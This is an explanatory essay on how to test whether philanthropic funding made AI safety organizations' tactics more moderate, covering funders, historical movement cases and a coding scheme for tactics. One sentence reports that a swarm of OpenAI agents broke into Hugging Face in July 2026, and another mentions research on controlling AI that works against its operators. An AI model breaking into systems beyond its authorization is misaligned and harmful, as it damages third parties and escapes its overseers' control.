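# Did Philanthropic Funding Moderate the Tactics of AI Safety Organizations? How the Claim Can Be Tested

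## AI safety organizations, their funders and the suspicion of influence

AI safety organizations try to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm through misuse, accident or the loss of human control. Most are nonprofits with little to sell, so they depend on donations, and a handful of very rich donors have supplied much of the money. Some of those donors, and some of the advisers who direct their giving, also have personal or financial ties to the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Critics suspect that the money has made the organizations less confrontational. This suspicion is an instance of the channeling hypothesis, which holds that foundation funding makes a movement's tactics more moderate than they would otherwise have been.

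### The range of tactics

Much of the work happens out of public view. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, studies AI control, meaning ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does policy research on how governments and companies might manage the technology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical knowledge in US government offices, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies American lawmakers. Research, advice, placements and private contact with companies or officials are called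 *inside tactics*.

*Outside tactics* apply public pressure through campaigns, open letters, protests and mass lobbying. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht two months later and which held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A single group can use both outside and inside tactics. PauseAI US, a separate organization, was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill in April 2026 as well as meetings with members of Congress.

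Stop AI goes further and uses civil disobedience. Its two founders had been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she threw them out for wanting to break the law. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, went to jail in San Francisco in December 2025, accused of defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. Stop AI says it had removed both men from the group that year.

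Funding partly matches these differences. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, while PauseAI's largest single funder is FLI. The pattern is hard to interpret because a donor who likes research will fund researchers whether or not the money changes anyone's behavior.

### Who pays, and how they decide

The largest fortune behind the field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds and distributes the money, while a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, researches and recommends the grants. Observer puts the foundation's assets at about $10 billion as of November 2025. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *The story behind our new name*, it says its people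 worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history. It now advises other donors too, and people in the field dispute how much of the money it directs still comes from Good Ventures.

Coefficient's staff usually find grantees through their own research rather than applications, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted in summer 2026 on a forum for effective altruism, the movement to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. One grantmaker investigates, and a typical grant then needs active sign-off from only one other person. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the example of a $10 million grant that staff approved 12 days after the first conversation. The donors can also give input on decisions. In the earliest days, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. Staff later had more autonomy, but Open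 Philanthropy's leadership then acknowledged that some decisions would again reflect the couple's input.

Open Philanthropy also had a stated theory of what to fund. In late 2020, its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* described "sign uncertainty". For many goals, including tighter regulation, the staff could not tell whether success would help or hurt in the long run. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one for every $25,000. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the grant backfires and destroys 100 units, the expected value drops to 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

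A funder who reasons like this will favor research, training and expert advice. Open Philanthropy's priorities did, though they left room for advocacy on goals its staff had come to trust. Whatever its effect on grantees, this reasoning gives a funder a reason, unrelated to protecting AI companies, to prefer quiet work.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which spreads the judgment over more people. Outside evaluators, called Recommenders, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn specifies in a similar way how much he wants to defer to each Recommender. The Recommenders can simulate many ways of dividing the money, debate them, and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, and SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*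 reports $34.33 million in recommendations, a few of them for work outside AI.

The Recommenders do not all want the same things. Encode, an advocacy group, received $516,000, of which $504,000 came from the three Recommenders on a track concerned with freedom and only $12,000 from the six on the main track. In the same round, GovAI received $756,000, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a quite different organization that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, received $1.6 million. The money still comes from one man, Tallinn. According to the 2026 call from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), applicants can be sure of consideration only if they first win an advance grant from one of the "speculators" whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked. Tallinn's declared priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which few AI companies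 would choose for themselves.

FLI both campaigns and makes grants, and it owes its independence largely to one unexpectedly large donation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it shiba inu tokens, another cryptocurrency. He expected FLI to get $10–25 million for them, but it got roughly $500 million and turned toward political advocacy, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (2026). That money lets FLI's leaders decide what to support without asking a larger foundation to renew their budget. They did not always have this freedom, and FLI received grants from Open Philanthropy between 2015 and 2018.

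The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes smaller grants. It uses donations to give $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The FTX Future Fund was far bigger. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and its staff gave budgets to outsiders, who helped choose the grants. The fund ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Nonprofits that had counted on promised grants never received them, and others had to return money.

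For the field as a whole the bulletin has the most recent figures, many of them, by its own warning, best guesses from public information. Its five largest funders, by expected giving in 2026, are these:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
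| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The estimate of about $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund is weak because the fund has not published a payout report for a long time. Coefficient Giving reports its own totals as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects $1 billion or more in 2026. Its 2025 total may differ from the bulletin's because it counts technical safety, security and field-building, while the bulletin adds up the public grants of two whole funds.

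### Why people suspect influence

By the bulletin's numbers, Coefficient moved nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and will move a little over half of the 2026 total. Both shares are rough because some money appears in two rows and FLI has no row. Even so, an organization that fell out with Coefficient in 2025 would have had trouble finding another donor of comparable size. Also, only a small number of people decide where the money goes. According to the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, though recruiters have a strong incentive to make a job sound important.

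The funders also have ties to AI companies. Good Ventures gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. In 2021 Moskovitz invested in the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Forbes India reported that Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no part of OpenAI, but that their Anthropic stake was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025. They had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna explained that any significant return would go back into philanthropy, and that the move would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

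It does answer the charge that the couple stand to get richer. But if Anthropic prospers, they will have more to give away, and a philanthropist with no interest in personal wealth may still care about that. The same problem applies to other funders. Tallinn led the same 2021 round, FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic a year later, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. However, if a stake in an AI company were enough to make a funder insist on moderate tactics, Tallinn's support for MIRI would be hard to explain.

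Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He had also once shared a group house with her brother Dario, now its chief executive, according to a forum post that Longterm Wiki reproduces. In 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking, though he had overseen it in the past, and that he considered it a significant problem if people were confused about that. He also wanted to get away from the power dynamics that come with philanthropy, and he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his part in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being, and went to work for Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had been at Open Philanthropy since 2019,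 left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient of declining to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The remark appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), which discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder. This illustrates how hard it is to find observers of the field who are not funded by its donors.

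Coefficient's people reject the charge. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Alexander Berger, its chief executive, told Smith, adding that he did not think they had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with the work. The legal team can then require an independent reviewer or remove the person from the investigation, and staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible for an employee with a friend at a grantee, but they do not cover the holdings of the donors whose money the employee is directing, and they can do little about a grantee who guesses what a donor would like and acts on the guess.

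A more direct reply is that grantees do criticize AI companies. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker, said he wanted people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", and he published a colleague's sample of staff and grantees criticizing the companies. He called it a convenience sample, and he had to withdraw two names because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication. The rest of the list is good evidence that a grantee can criticize Anthropic or OpenAI in public, but it doesn't show how many held back or how much sharper the criticism might have been.

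Nobody can observe directly how an organization would have acted with different funding, because each has only one funding history. Some organizations might not have existed without philanthropy, which would leave no alternative tactics to compare. Berger told Smith, for example, that safety infrastructure like Redwood's "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Other groups would have found money elsewhere, from Tallinn, FLI, small donors or a government, and for them it makes sense to ask whether they would have acted differently.

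## What the channeling hypothesis claims

The channeling hypothesis compares the tactics of a group that has a funder's money with the tactics the same group would have used without it. Suppose a researcher scores tactics on a scale where higher numbers mean more confrontation, such as the percentage of staff time that goes to outside tactics. For any one group,

*effect of the funding = score with the funding − score without it*

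and the hypothesis predicts a negative result. If the group took the grant, its score without the grant is a *counterfactual*, a fact about a history that didn't happen. A researcher has to estimate it from another group, from the same group at another time, or from the word of people who were there.

"Without the funding" can also mean several things. Suppose an advocacy group funded by a grant from Coefficient Giving spends 20 percent of its staff time on outside tactics. It would have spent 30 percent with Jaan Tallinn's money and 50 percent with small donations. The effect of Coefficient's grant is then −10 points compared with Tallinn's money and −30 points compared with small donations. The first comparison isolates the effect of what is specific to Coefficient, while the second also includes the effects of having any large grant, such as a payroll the group is afraid to lose. A critic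 who accuses Coefficient of moderating the field therefore has to specify the alternative.

Moderation can mean less confrontational tactics, milder demands or softer public language, and these don't always change together. If a group gave up protests while hardening its demands, a single combined moderation score might show no change.

The *average effect on funded groups* is the mean effect across the groups that received money. It excludes groups that would not exist without philanthropy, which may include Redwood Research.

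The effect on the whole field is a separate quantity: the field's score with the funding minus what that score would have been without the funder. It includes the effect of groups that grew, shrank, started or closed because of the money. In a field of ten groups with ten staff each, suppose five groups only do research and five only campaign, so campaigning is half of the field's labor. A funder who prefers research then pays for each research group to grow to 40 staff. The field now has 200 researchers and 50 campaigners, so campaigning has fallen to 20 percent of its labor. The average effect on funded groups is zero because no group has changed what it does, but the effect on the field is −30 percentage points.

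This imaginary field has as many campaigners as before and they make up a smaller share of it, so whether it has become more moderate depends partly on the measure. But if 20 of the new researchers would otherwise have joined the campaigning groups, the funding has reduced the amount of campaigning as well as its share. If a funded group softens and its most impatient members leave to start another, however, the field can end up about as confrontational as it would have been without the funding.

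A negative effect is not necessarily bad. Scholars have long disagreed about this, as Elkind recounts in *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement Change the International Population...* (2015). Some argued that foundation money weakens movements whose power lies in disruption. Others found that paid staff can hold a coalition together when public support is low. Someone who shares Open Philanthropy's old worry that even well-meant advocacy can backfire might be glad that a particular campaign never happened. A test of the hypothesis can show only whether the funding moderated anyone, not whether doing so was good.

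### Selection and transformation

Foundations often prefer moderate groups. Between 1961 and 2000 they favored environmental groups that avoided protest, according to *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (2017). McGarry (2003) described a study in which most grant money for peace work went to elite organizations engaged in research and education, and added that more systematic causal evidence was needed on how foundations choose. This kind of preference is *selection*, in which the funder picks groups that are already moderate and does not change them.

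*Transformation* means that a group changes its tactics because it has, or hopes for, a funder's money. Francis (2019) makes one of the most detailed historical arguments for something like it. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, she argues that funders used their financial leverage to move the NAACP, a US civil rights organization, away from fighting lynching and mob violence and toward education. She calls this "movement capture".

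Francis described her method on Grossmann's political science podcast for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. She sorted the business in the NAACP's board minutes into racial violence, education, labor and voting. Racial violence dominated from 1911 until the late 1920s. Attention to education grew rapidly around 1930, when the Garland Fund, a foundation, decided to pay for work on it. The NAACP's leaders had wanted the fund to pay for legal work against racial violence, but the organization could barely cover its basic expenses and had no other foundation support. The fund planned to give $100,000 but lost money in the Depression and gave less than $30,000. Education still remained central to the NAACP's legal work, so if Francis is right, a grant's influence can outlast the money.

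This is good evidence that the agenda changed with the funding, because Francis has records from before and after the grant and knows what the leaders wanted. It is weaker evidence of moderation. The leaders hoped to bring lawsuits about violence and ended up bringing lawsuits about schools, so the subject changed but the tactic stayed much the same, and Francis does not claim that education was a timid subject. She also found only hints that leaders objected to the change, and no instance of one telling the fund so outright. As Grossmann observed, nobody knows what would have happened if the philanthropists had listened more to the activists.

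The California farmworker movement of the 1960s and 1970s is a closer match because its funders distinguished between tactics. Erica Kohl-Arenas, who studied the correspondence between the movement and its funders, told Grossmann that foundations would pay for housing, health and education but not for strikes, boycotts or picket lines. They would fund the service work only through separate nonprofits, so Cesar Chavez, one of the movement's leaders, set some up. He called them the "Hustling Arm of the Union", which suggests that he expected to take the money and keep the union militant.

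Kohl-Arenas thinks the nonprofits did change the movement, because they became a safe place to retreat to when the struggle got hard. But she also credits foundations with helping to build the movement's leadership before the strikes and perhaps for a year or two into them. If she is right about both, the same funders made the movement more confrontational at first and less so later, and their average effect over the whole period could be near zero.

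Funding can change a group even if the funder forbids nothing. According to Elkind, many scholars have found that grants encourage groups to hire paid staff and adopt formal hierarchies, and that professional groups tend to work through official channels instead of disrupting them. On this account, professional staffing is a *mediator*, a step on the path by which funding affects tactics. A researcher who compared only groups with equally professional staffs would miss this part of the effect and might conclude that funding made no difference.

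### Moderation before the grant

A group can also change before it receives any money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Warping Effects of Philanthropy* reports that Francis and other scholars worry that organizers will move away from radical stances once they start looking for philanthropic funding. This change, called *anticipation*, is a form of transformation, but it needs separate treatment because it can spoil some of the most natural tests.

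Suppose a group cuts the time it spends on outside tactics from 50 percent to 30 percent in the year before it applies for a grant, and stays at 30 percent after winning it. A before-and-after comparison that starts on the day of the grant will show no change, and a comparison with a rejected applicant that made the same cut will show no difference. Yet the prospect of funding lowered both groups' share of time on outside tactics by 20 percentage points. To detect this effect, a study has to estimate what the group would have done with no hope of the grant, which is harder than finding a group that was rejected.

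Some anticipation is self-censorship, in which people withhold a statement or action they favor because it might hurt their funding. Anticipation can also shape plans without feeling like censorship, as when a founder reads a funder's published priorities, writes a plan to fit them, and comes to like the plan.

### Building a field

Funding can also change which organizations, careers and norms exist, so that the field as a whole changes even if no single group does. This is called *field-shaping*, and Tim Bartley's *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007) is the standard study of it. It covers forest certification, in which an independent body checks how a forest is managed and the wood can carry a label. According to Elkind's summary, foundations coordinated their grants so that very different organizations came into regular contact, agreed on what sort of action was appropriate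 and joined a common project. As the field grew, organizations with no direct connection to the funders also joined.

The foundations' own records support much of this. MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists a grant of $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international organization to monitor certification. Environmental groups, industry and others set up that organization, the Forest Stewardship Council, in 1993. Fran Korten, a grantmaker at the Ford Foundation, then looked for other funders to help bring certification to the American lumber industry. According to the Ford Foundation's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*, the resulting network involved 35 to 40 organizations, and its grantmakers paid for new institutions and helped find people to lead them. Michael Northrop of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund counted "ten, maybe fifteen institutions" that foundations had started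 or supported.

Northrop's foundation also spent money on possible opponents. Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* explains that the fund supported the Western Ancient Forest Campaign and the Wilderness Society's media strategy to "educate" grassroots activists who might have been hostile to certification. This is unusually direct evidence that a funder wanted to soften grassroots opposition, though it does not show how many activists changed their minds. The Ford Foundation case study ends by warning that when funders develop a "too-unified" vision, grantees may hear their suggestions as orders.

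Scholars disagree about how far Bartley's case supports the channeling hypothesis. Edward Walker, in a chapter of Jasper and Duyvendak's *Players and Arenas* (2015), reads Bartley as showing that foundations funded certification instead of groups that might boycott timber companies. Elkind reads him as showing that foundations also supported some groups that used disruptive tactics, and that funders and moderate grantees then used the disruption to win changes from institutions. Both agree that the money favored the moderate project. Bartley himself thought that protest and certification sometimes helped each other. This is plausible, because a company that fears a boycott has a reason to want the label. Showing that the foundations made the whole movement more moderate would still require knowing how many boycotts there would have been without certification.

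Walker's chapter mentions a simpler example of field-shaping. Fabio Rojas, who studied the growth of Black Studies, found that by the 1970s and 1980s the Ford Foundation had shifted its funding from African American political organizations to university departments. A political organization could have kept all its tactics and still lost funding to those departments.

Field-shaping can also make a movement more ambitious. Elkind examined 8,103 grants that five foundations made between 1990 and 2005, many of which helped women's health and rights advocates challenge the prevailing approach to population policy. Before a United Nations conference in Cairo in 1994, the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations helped the advocates get into official negotiations that had previously excluded such groups. She considers this disruptive even though it involved no protest. Inside tactics can therefore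 serve bold demands. Elkind also found that grants to research institutions outside the movement had helped it, so a study of only a movement's own organizations will miss some of what funders did.

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes four ways the field developed and passed on its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Donors can pay for all of these. If career advice, forums and prizes all steer a newcomer toward research, the newcomer may never consider organizing a protest, even though no funder asked any organization to give up protests. This would be field-shaping if the donors' money made research the obvious choice, but the newcomer might have preferred research anyway.

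### Funders with mixed aims

People who describe channeling often attribute a motive to the funders. Walker, drawing on work by Debra Minkoff and Jon Agnone, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In one, foundations support moderate groups more or less deliberately to protect their own elite position. In the other, groups need money to survive, and the demands of getting it push them toward moderation and professional staffing, whatever the funder wants. For example, a foundation's reporting requirements could moderate its grantees even if the foundation wanted them to use confrontational tactics.

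Walker thinks both versions are too narrow because foundations have donors, peers and interests of their own. He tested this on 82 foundations attached to large health companies, using tax records from 1995 to 2007. When other health foundations in the same metropolitan area gave 10 percent more, a company's foundation gave about 8.5 percent more the following year. An increase in the number of disease advocacy groups also predicted more giving, but pressures from peers and parent companies explained more of the variation. His data cover how much foundations gave and to whom, so they can't show whether any recipient changed its tactics.

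Foundations attached to drug and medical device companies gave much more to health advocacy groups than those attached to insurers or hospitals did. Walker explains that these groups raise awareness of conditions that the companies' products treat. Self-interest can therefore lead a funder to want advocacy groups to be more vocal.

The same is possible in AI safety, where Tallinn or the Future of Life Institute might push a grantee toward more confrontation while another funder pushed it toward moderation. An average over all funders could then hide both effects. Foundation staff don't always want what their donors want either. Elkind found that staff anticipated their boards' reactions and limited their recommendations to what they thought the boards would accept, while also trying to change the boards' minds. Because motives are mixed, the hypothesis is better defined by what the funding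 did than by what anyone intended.

### Explanations without channeling

Money may enlarge what a group already does. If a grant lets a group grow from 7 researchers and 3 campaigners to 28 researchers and 12 campaigners, its division of labor stays the same. But it will seem to have become an academic institute to someone who counts only its research papers, and more militant to someone who counts only its rallies. Enlargement is an alternative to transformation, but it is compatible with field-shaping, because a funder who enlarges mostly research groups will still tilt the field toward research.

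Funders may also follow movements instead of leading them. Herbert Haines, who studied the funding of civil rights groups, described a "radical flank effect", in which confrontational protest by some groups leads foundations to give more to moderate ones. If this mechanism is at work, moderate groups' budgets will grow after a wave of protest, and an observer who looks only at budgets may conclude that funding caused a shift that the protests set off. Jenkins and Eckert's work on the civil rights movement is also part of this debate.

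In AI safety, neither funding nor activity consistently comes first. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that funding and research "almost never arrive together". Scientific attention to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was about 37 times what its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while funding for governance ran ahead of publications. The interpretability figure may be high partly because AI companies pay for much of that research themselves. These figures concern research output, so they provide little evidence about whether funders led or followed on protest.

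Finally, a donor and a group may favor the same tactics because they share a belief. Some early AI safety advocates thought that alarming the public would do more harm than good. Donors who agreed would fund groups that avoided doing so, and founders who agreed would choose that approach even without the funding. The shared belief would be a *confounder*, a cause of both the funding and the tactics that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

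The usual remedy is to compare groups whose leaders hold the same belief. This works if the leaders held that belief before their groups received the money. If they acquired it through a fellowship or forum that the donor paid for, the belief is a mediator, and the comparison will hide part of the funding's effect.

### How a large gap can mislead

Comparing funded and unfunded groups proves little about whether funding moderates tactics, because the groups a funder chooses may already be cautious. In a hypothetical field of 100 groups, 50 are cautious and 50 are confrontational. A funder backs 40 of the cautious groups and 10 of the confrontational ones, and changes none of them. Only 20 percent of the 50 funded groups are then confrontational, compared with 80 percent of the 50 unfunded groups. This 60-point gap comes entirely from which groups the funder selected.

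If the funding moderates five of the 10 confrontational groups it supports, only five of the 50 funded groups remain confrontational. The confrontational share of funded groups falls from 20 percent to 10, and the gap widens to 70 points. The average effect on funded groups is that 10-point drop, so treating the whole gap as the effect would give an estimate seven times too large.

In this example, a researcher who also knows how each group behaved at the start can easily recover the true effect. Half of the confrontational groups that got money became cautious, while none of the unfunded ones did. The originally cautious groups stayed cautious with or without funding. Since confrontational groups made up a fifth of the funded groups, funding caused 10 percent of all funded groups to become cautious.

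This method fails if groups change their tactics in anticipation of a grant. Suppose the five groups converted before they applied, and the researcher's records began on the day they applied. They would look like cautious groups that the funder happened to pick, and the estimated effect would be zero. Suppose also that five other confrontational groups softened in the hope of a grant and the funder turned them down. Only 70 percent of the unfunded groups would then be confrontational, and the gap would return to 60 points.

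| What happens | Confrontational groups among the funded | Confrontational groups among the unfunded | Gap | Groups that moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 points | 0 |
| Funding converts five grantees | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 70 points | 5 |
| Five hopeful groups that the funder rejects also soften | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 60 points | 10 |

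A researcher who saw only the gap could not distinguish a field in which nobody moderated from one in which ten groups did.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and most predict that funded groups will use milder tactics than unfunded ones. Their predictions differ more about groups that started out alike, what people remember, and the order of events. The predictions below are tendencies, so a single exception would not refute any of them.

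| Explanation | Comparisons | Testimony | Timing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Funded groups are milder and already were before they sought money | Grantmakers describe choosing safe groups, and grantees recall no pressure | Tactics stay level before and after a grant | Groups start out alike, and only those that win grants become milder |
| Transformation after a grant | Among groups that started alike, the funded ones become milder | Grantees recall dropping plans in order to keep a funder | Moderation follows the grant | Funded and unfunded groups that started alike stay alike |
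| Anticipation | Groups that seek grants soften whether or not they win, and groups that never seek them don't | Applicants, including rejected ones, recall holding back | Moderation comes before the application | Groups that hope for a grant behave like similar groups that have no such hope |
| Field-shaping | A field with the funder has a larger share of inside work than a similar field without one, even if single groups are steady | Newcomers say that funded jobs and training drew them into inside work | The mix changes over years as groups start, grow and close | Similar fields without the funder develop the same mix |
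| Enlargement | Funded groups are bigger but divide their time as before | Staff say the grant let them do more of the same | All of a group's activities grow together after a grant | Outside work shrinks while everything else grows |
| Funders follow movements | Money goes to groups and topics that are already growing | Grantmakers say that earlier activity caught their attention | Tactics change first and the money comes later | Tactics change only after money arrives or disappears for unrelated reasons, such as a donor's bankruptcy |
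| Shared belief | Groups with the same prior belief use similar tactics whether or not they have grants | People give strategic reasons that they already held before the money came | Tactics change when the belief does, whatever happens to the funding | Tactics change with the funding while beliefs stay the same |

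## Measuring tactics and dependence on a funder

Testing these predictions requires scoring what groups did and finding figures on who funded them. Staff time would be the best measure of tactics, but few groups publish it. A researcher can instead collect each group's public acts, such as reports, letters, testimony and protests, and score each act on its form, demand and language.

### A coding scheme

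Form is the way a group applies pressure, demand is what it wants companies or governments to do, and language is how bad it says the danger is. One workable scheme gives each a scale from 1 to 5:

| Score | Form | Demand | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private briefing or advice | Voluntary standards or more research | Unspecified "risks" or "dangers" |
| 2 | Published research, expert talk or testimony | Government preparation for possible limits later | Serious but limited harm, such as large cyberattacks |
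| 3 | Open letter or media campaign | Binding safety rules, such as audits or liability | Catastrophe or loss of control is possible |
| 4 | Lawful protest or mass lobbying | Slowing or pausing development now | Human extinction is possible |
| 5 | Civil disobedience | Banning some kinds of development | Extinction is likely or certain ("everyone dies") |

An act with no demand, or no mention of harm, scores 0 on that scale. If an act contains several demands, coders score the strongest. Forms 1 and 2 are inside tactics, and forms 3 to 5 are outside tactics.

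Coders also need a rule for what counts as one act. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering of activists who want a pause in AI development, which included sign-making, training in lobbying, meetings and a protest. Under this scheme, the protest and each meeting with a lawmaker's office count as separate acts, while the sign-making and training count as preparation. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* also reports that PauseAI's strategy seemed surprisingly reasonable up close, which is a good reason for coders to score what a group does and ignore its reputation.

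Private briefings enter the record only if someone mentions them, whereas protesters seek publicity, so the data will make most groups look more confrontational than they are. This bias matters less for comparisons over time, as long as groups keep disclosing their private meetings to the same extent. But a group that starts announcing those meetings will seem to have moderated even if its tactics haven't changed.

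### Three examples

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. An open letter scores 3 for form. The demand scores only 2 because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their warning that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" scores 3 for language. A 4 would be too high because, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the letter never spells out the full threat to human existence.

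A coder who relied on press coverage could easily get the demand wrong. The headline of CNN's report on the letter, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), would score 4. Coders should work from the original text wherever they can find it.

A much stronger demand can be made through a much milder tactic. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) drew on research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to propose a global treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. This was an expert talk (2) proposing a ban (5) because of existential risks to humanity (4).

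The last example is a protest by PauseAI US. On a donation page, the group describes protesting and lobbying as its two main areas of work and says its protests carry the general message to pause the training of the most advanced models. A lawful protest for a pause scores 4 for form and 4 for demand. The page refers only to "AI danger", which scores 1 for language, but a coder who has the speeches and signs from a particular protest should score those instead.

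| Act | Form | Demand | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Scher's treaty talk | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| PauseAI US protest, as the group describes it | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Adding these scores together would be a mistake, because the talk would total 11 and the protest 9, ranking a researcher who presents a treaty as more confrontational than a crowd outside a company's office. The scores are also only ranks, so the step from a briefing to a published report may not be as big as the step from a lawful protest to an arrest. It is therefore safer to report, for example, the percentage of a group's acts that score 4 or more for form than to report an average.

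PauseAI US makes a strong demand through lawful forms of action, unlike Stop AI. The distinction matters for the channeling hypothesis because a researcher who used demands as a stand-in for tactics would put the two groups in the same category. A funder might also influence a group's position on one scale but not the others, for example by welcoming research papers that propose a ban while refusing to pay for rallies.

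The scheme should also treat PauseAI and PauseAI US as two organizations. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a post about PauseAI, explains that PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach. Another post is titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The nonviolence pledge in PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* is therefore evidence about PauseAI alone. One commenter objected that the public will blame or credit both groups for whatever either does. That may be true, but a study of funding has to follow the organization that receives the money.

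The language scale measures how severe a danger someone describes, not how harshly they talk about people. Someone can call extinction likely without insulting anyone, so coders should record personal condemnation separately, as a yes or no. A commenter on the disendorsement post, for example, argued that a society that understood the danger would see AI developers as "reckless" or "creepy". A funder with friends at AI companies may mind such language most.

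### Agreement between coders

Some acts are hard to score. On another donation page, PauseAI US tells donors that it wants to slow AI "before it's too late". One coder might score this language 1 because it names no particular harm, and another might score it 3 because "too late" implies a catastrophe. The word "pause" is also hard to score. If a group wants development to stop until someone proves it safe, and nobody ever does, the pause becomes a ban. The table above follows the group's own wording and scores this demand 4. Another codebook might score every halt without an end date 5. Either rule can work if the coders agree on it before they start.

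At least two people should score the same acts independently, so that a researcher can check how often they agree. Simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two coders each decide whether 100 acts contain a demand of 4 or more. Both say no to 75 and yes to 15, and they disagree about the other 10, with each saying yes to five that the other rejects. They agree 90 percent of the time. But each said no to 80 acts, so two people who said no that often at random would agree on

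0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of them by luck. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible improvement over luck that the coders achieved:

(0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.8 indicates reliable coding, and one between about 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions. These coders should therefore discuss their disagreements, tighten the rules and try again on new acts. For the full five-point scales, a weighted version of kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

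The coders should not know who funded each group. Someone who believes that Coefficient Giving makes its grantees more moderate may read a grantee's ambiguous sentence as moderate. An assistant can remove names, logos and dates before the coders see the text, though they will still recognize famous documents.

### A scale that moves

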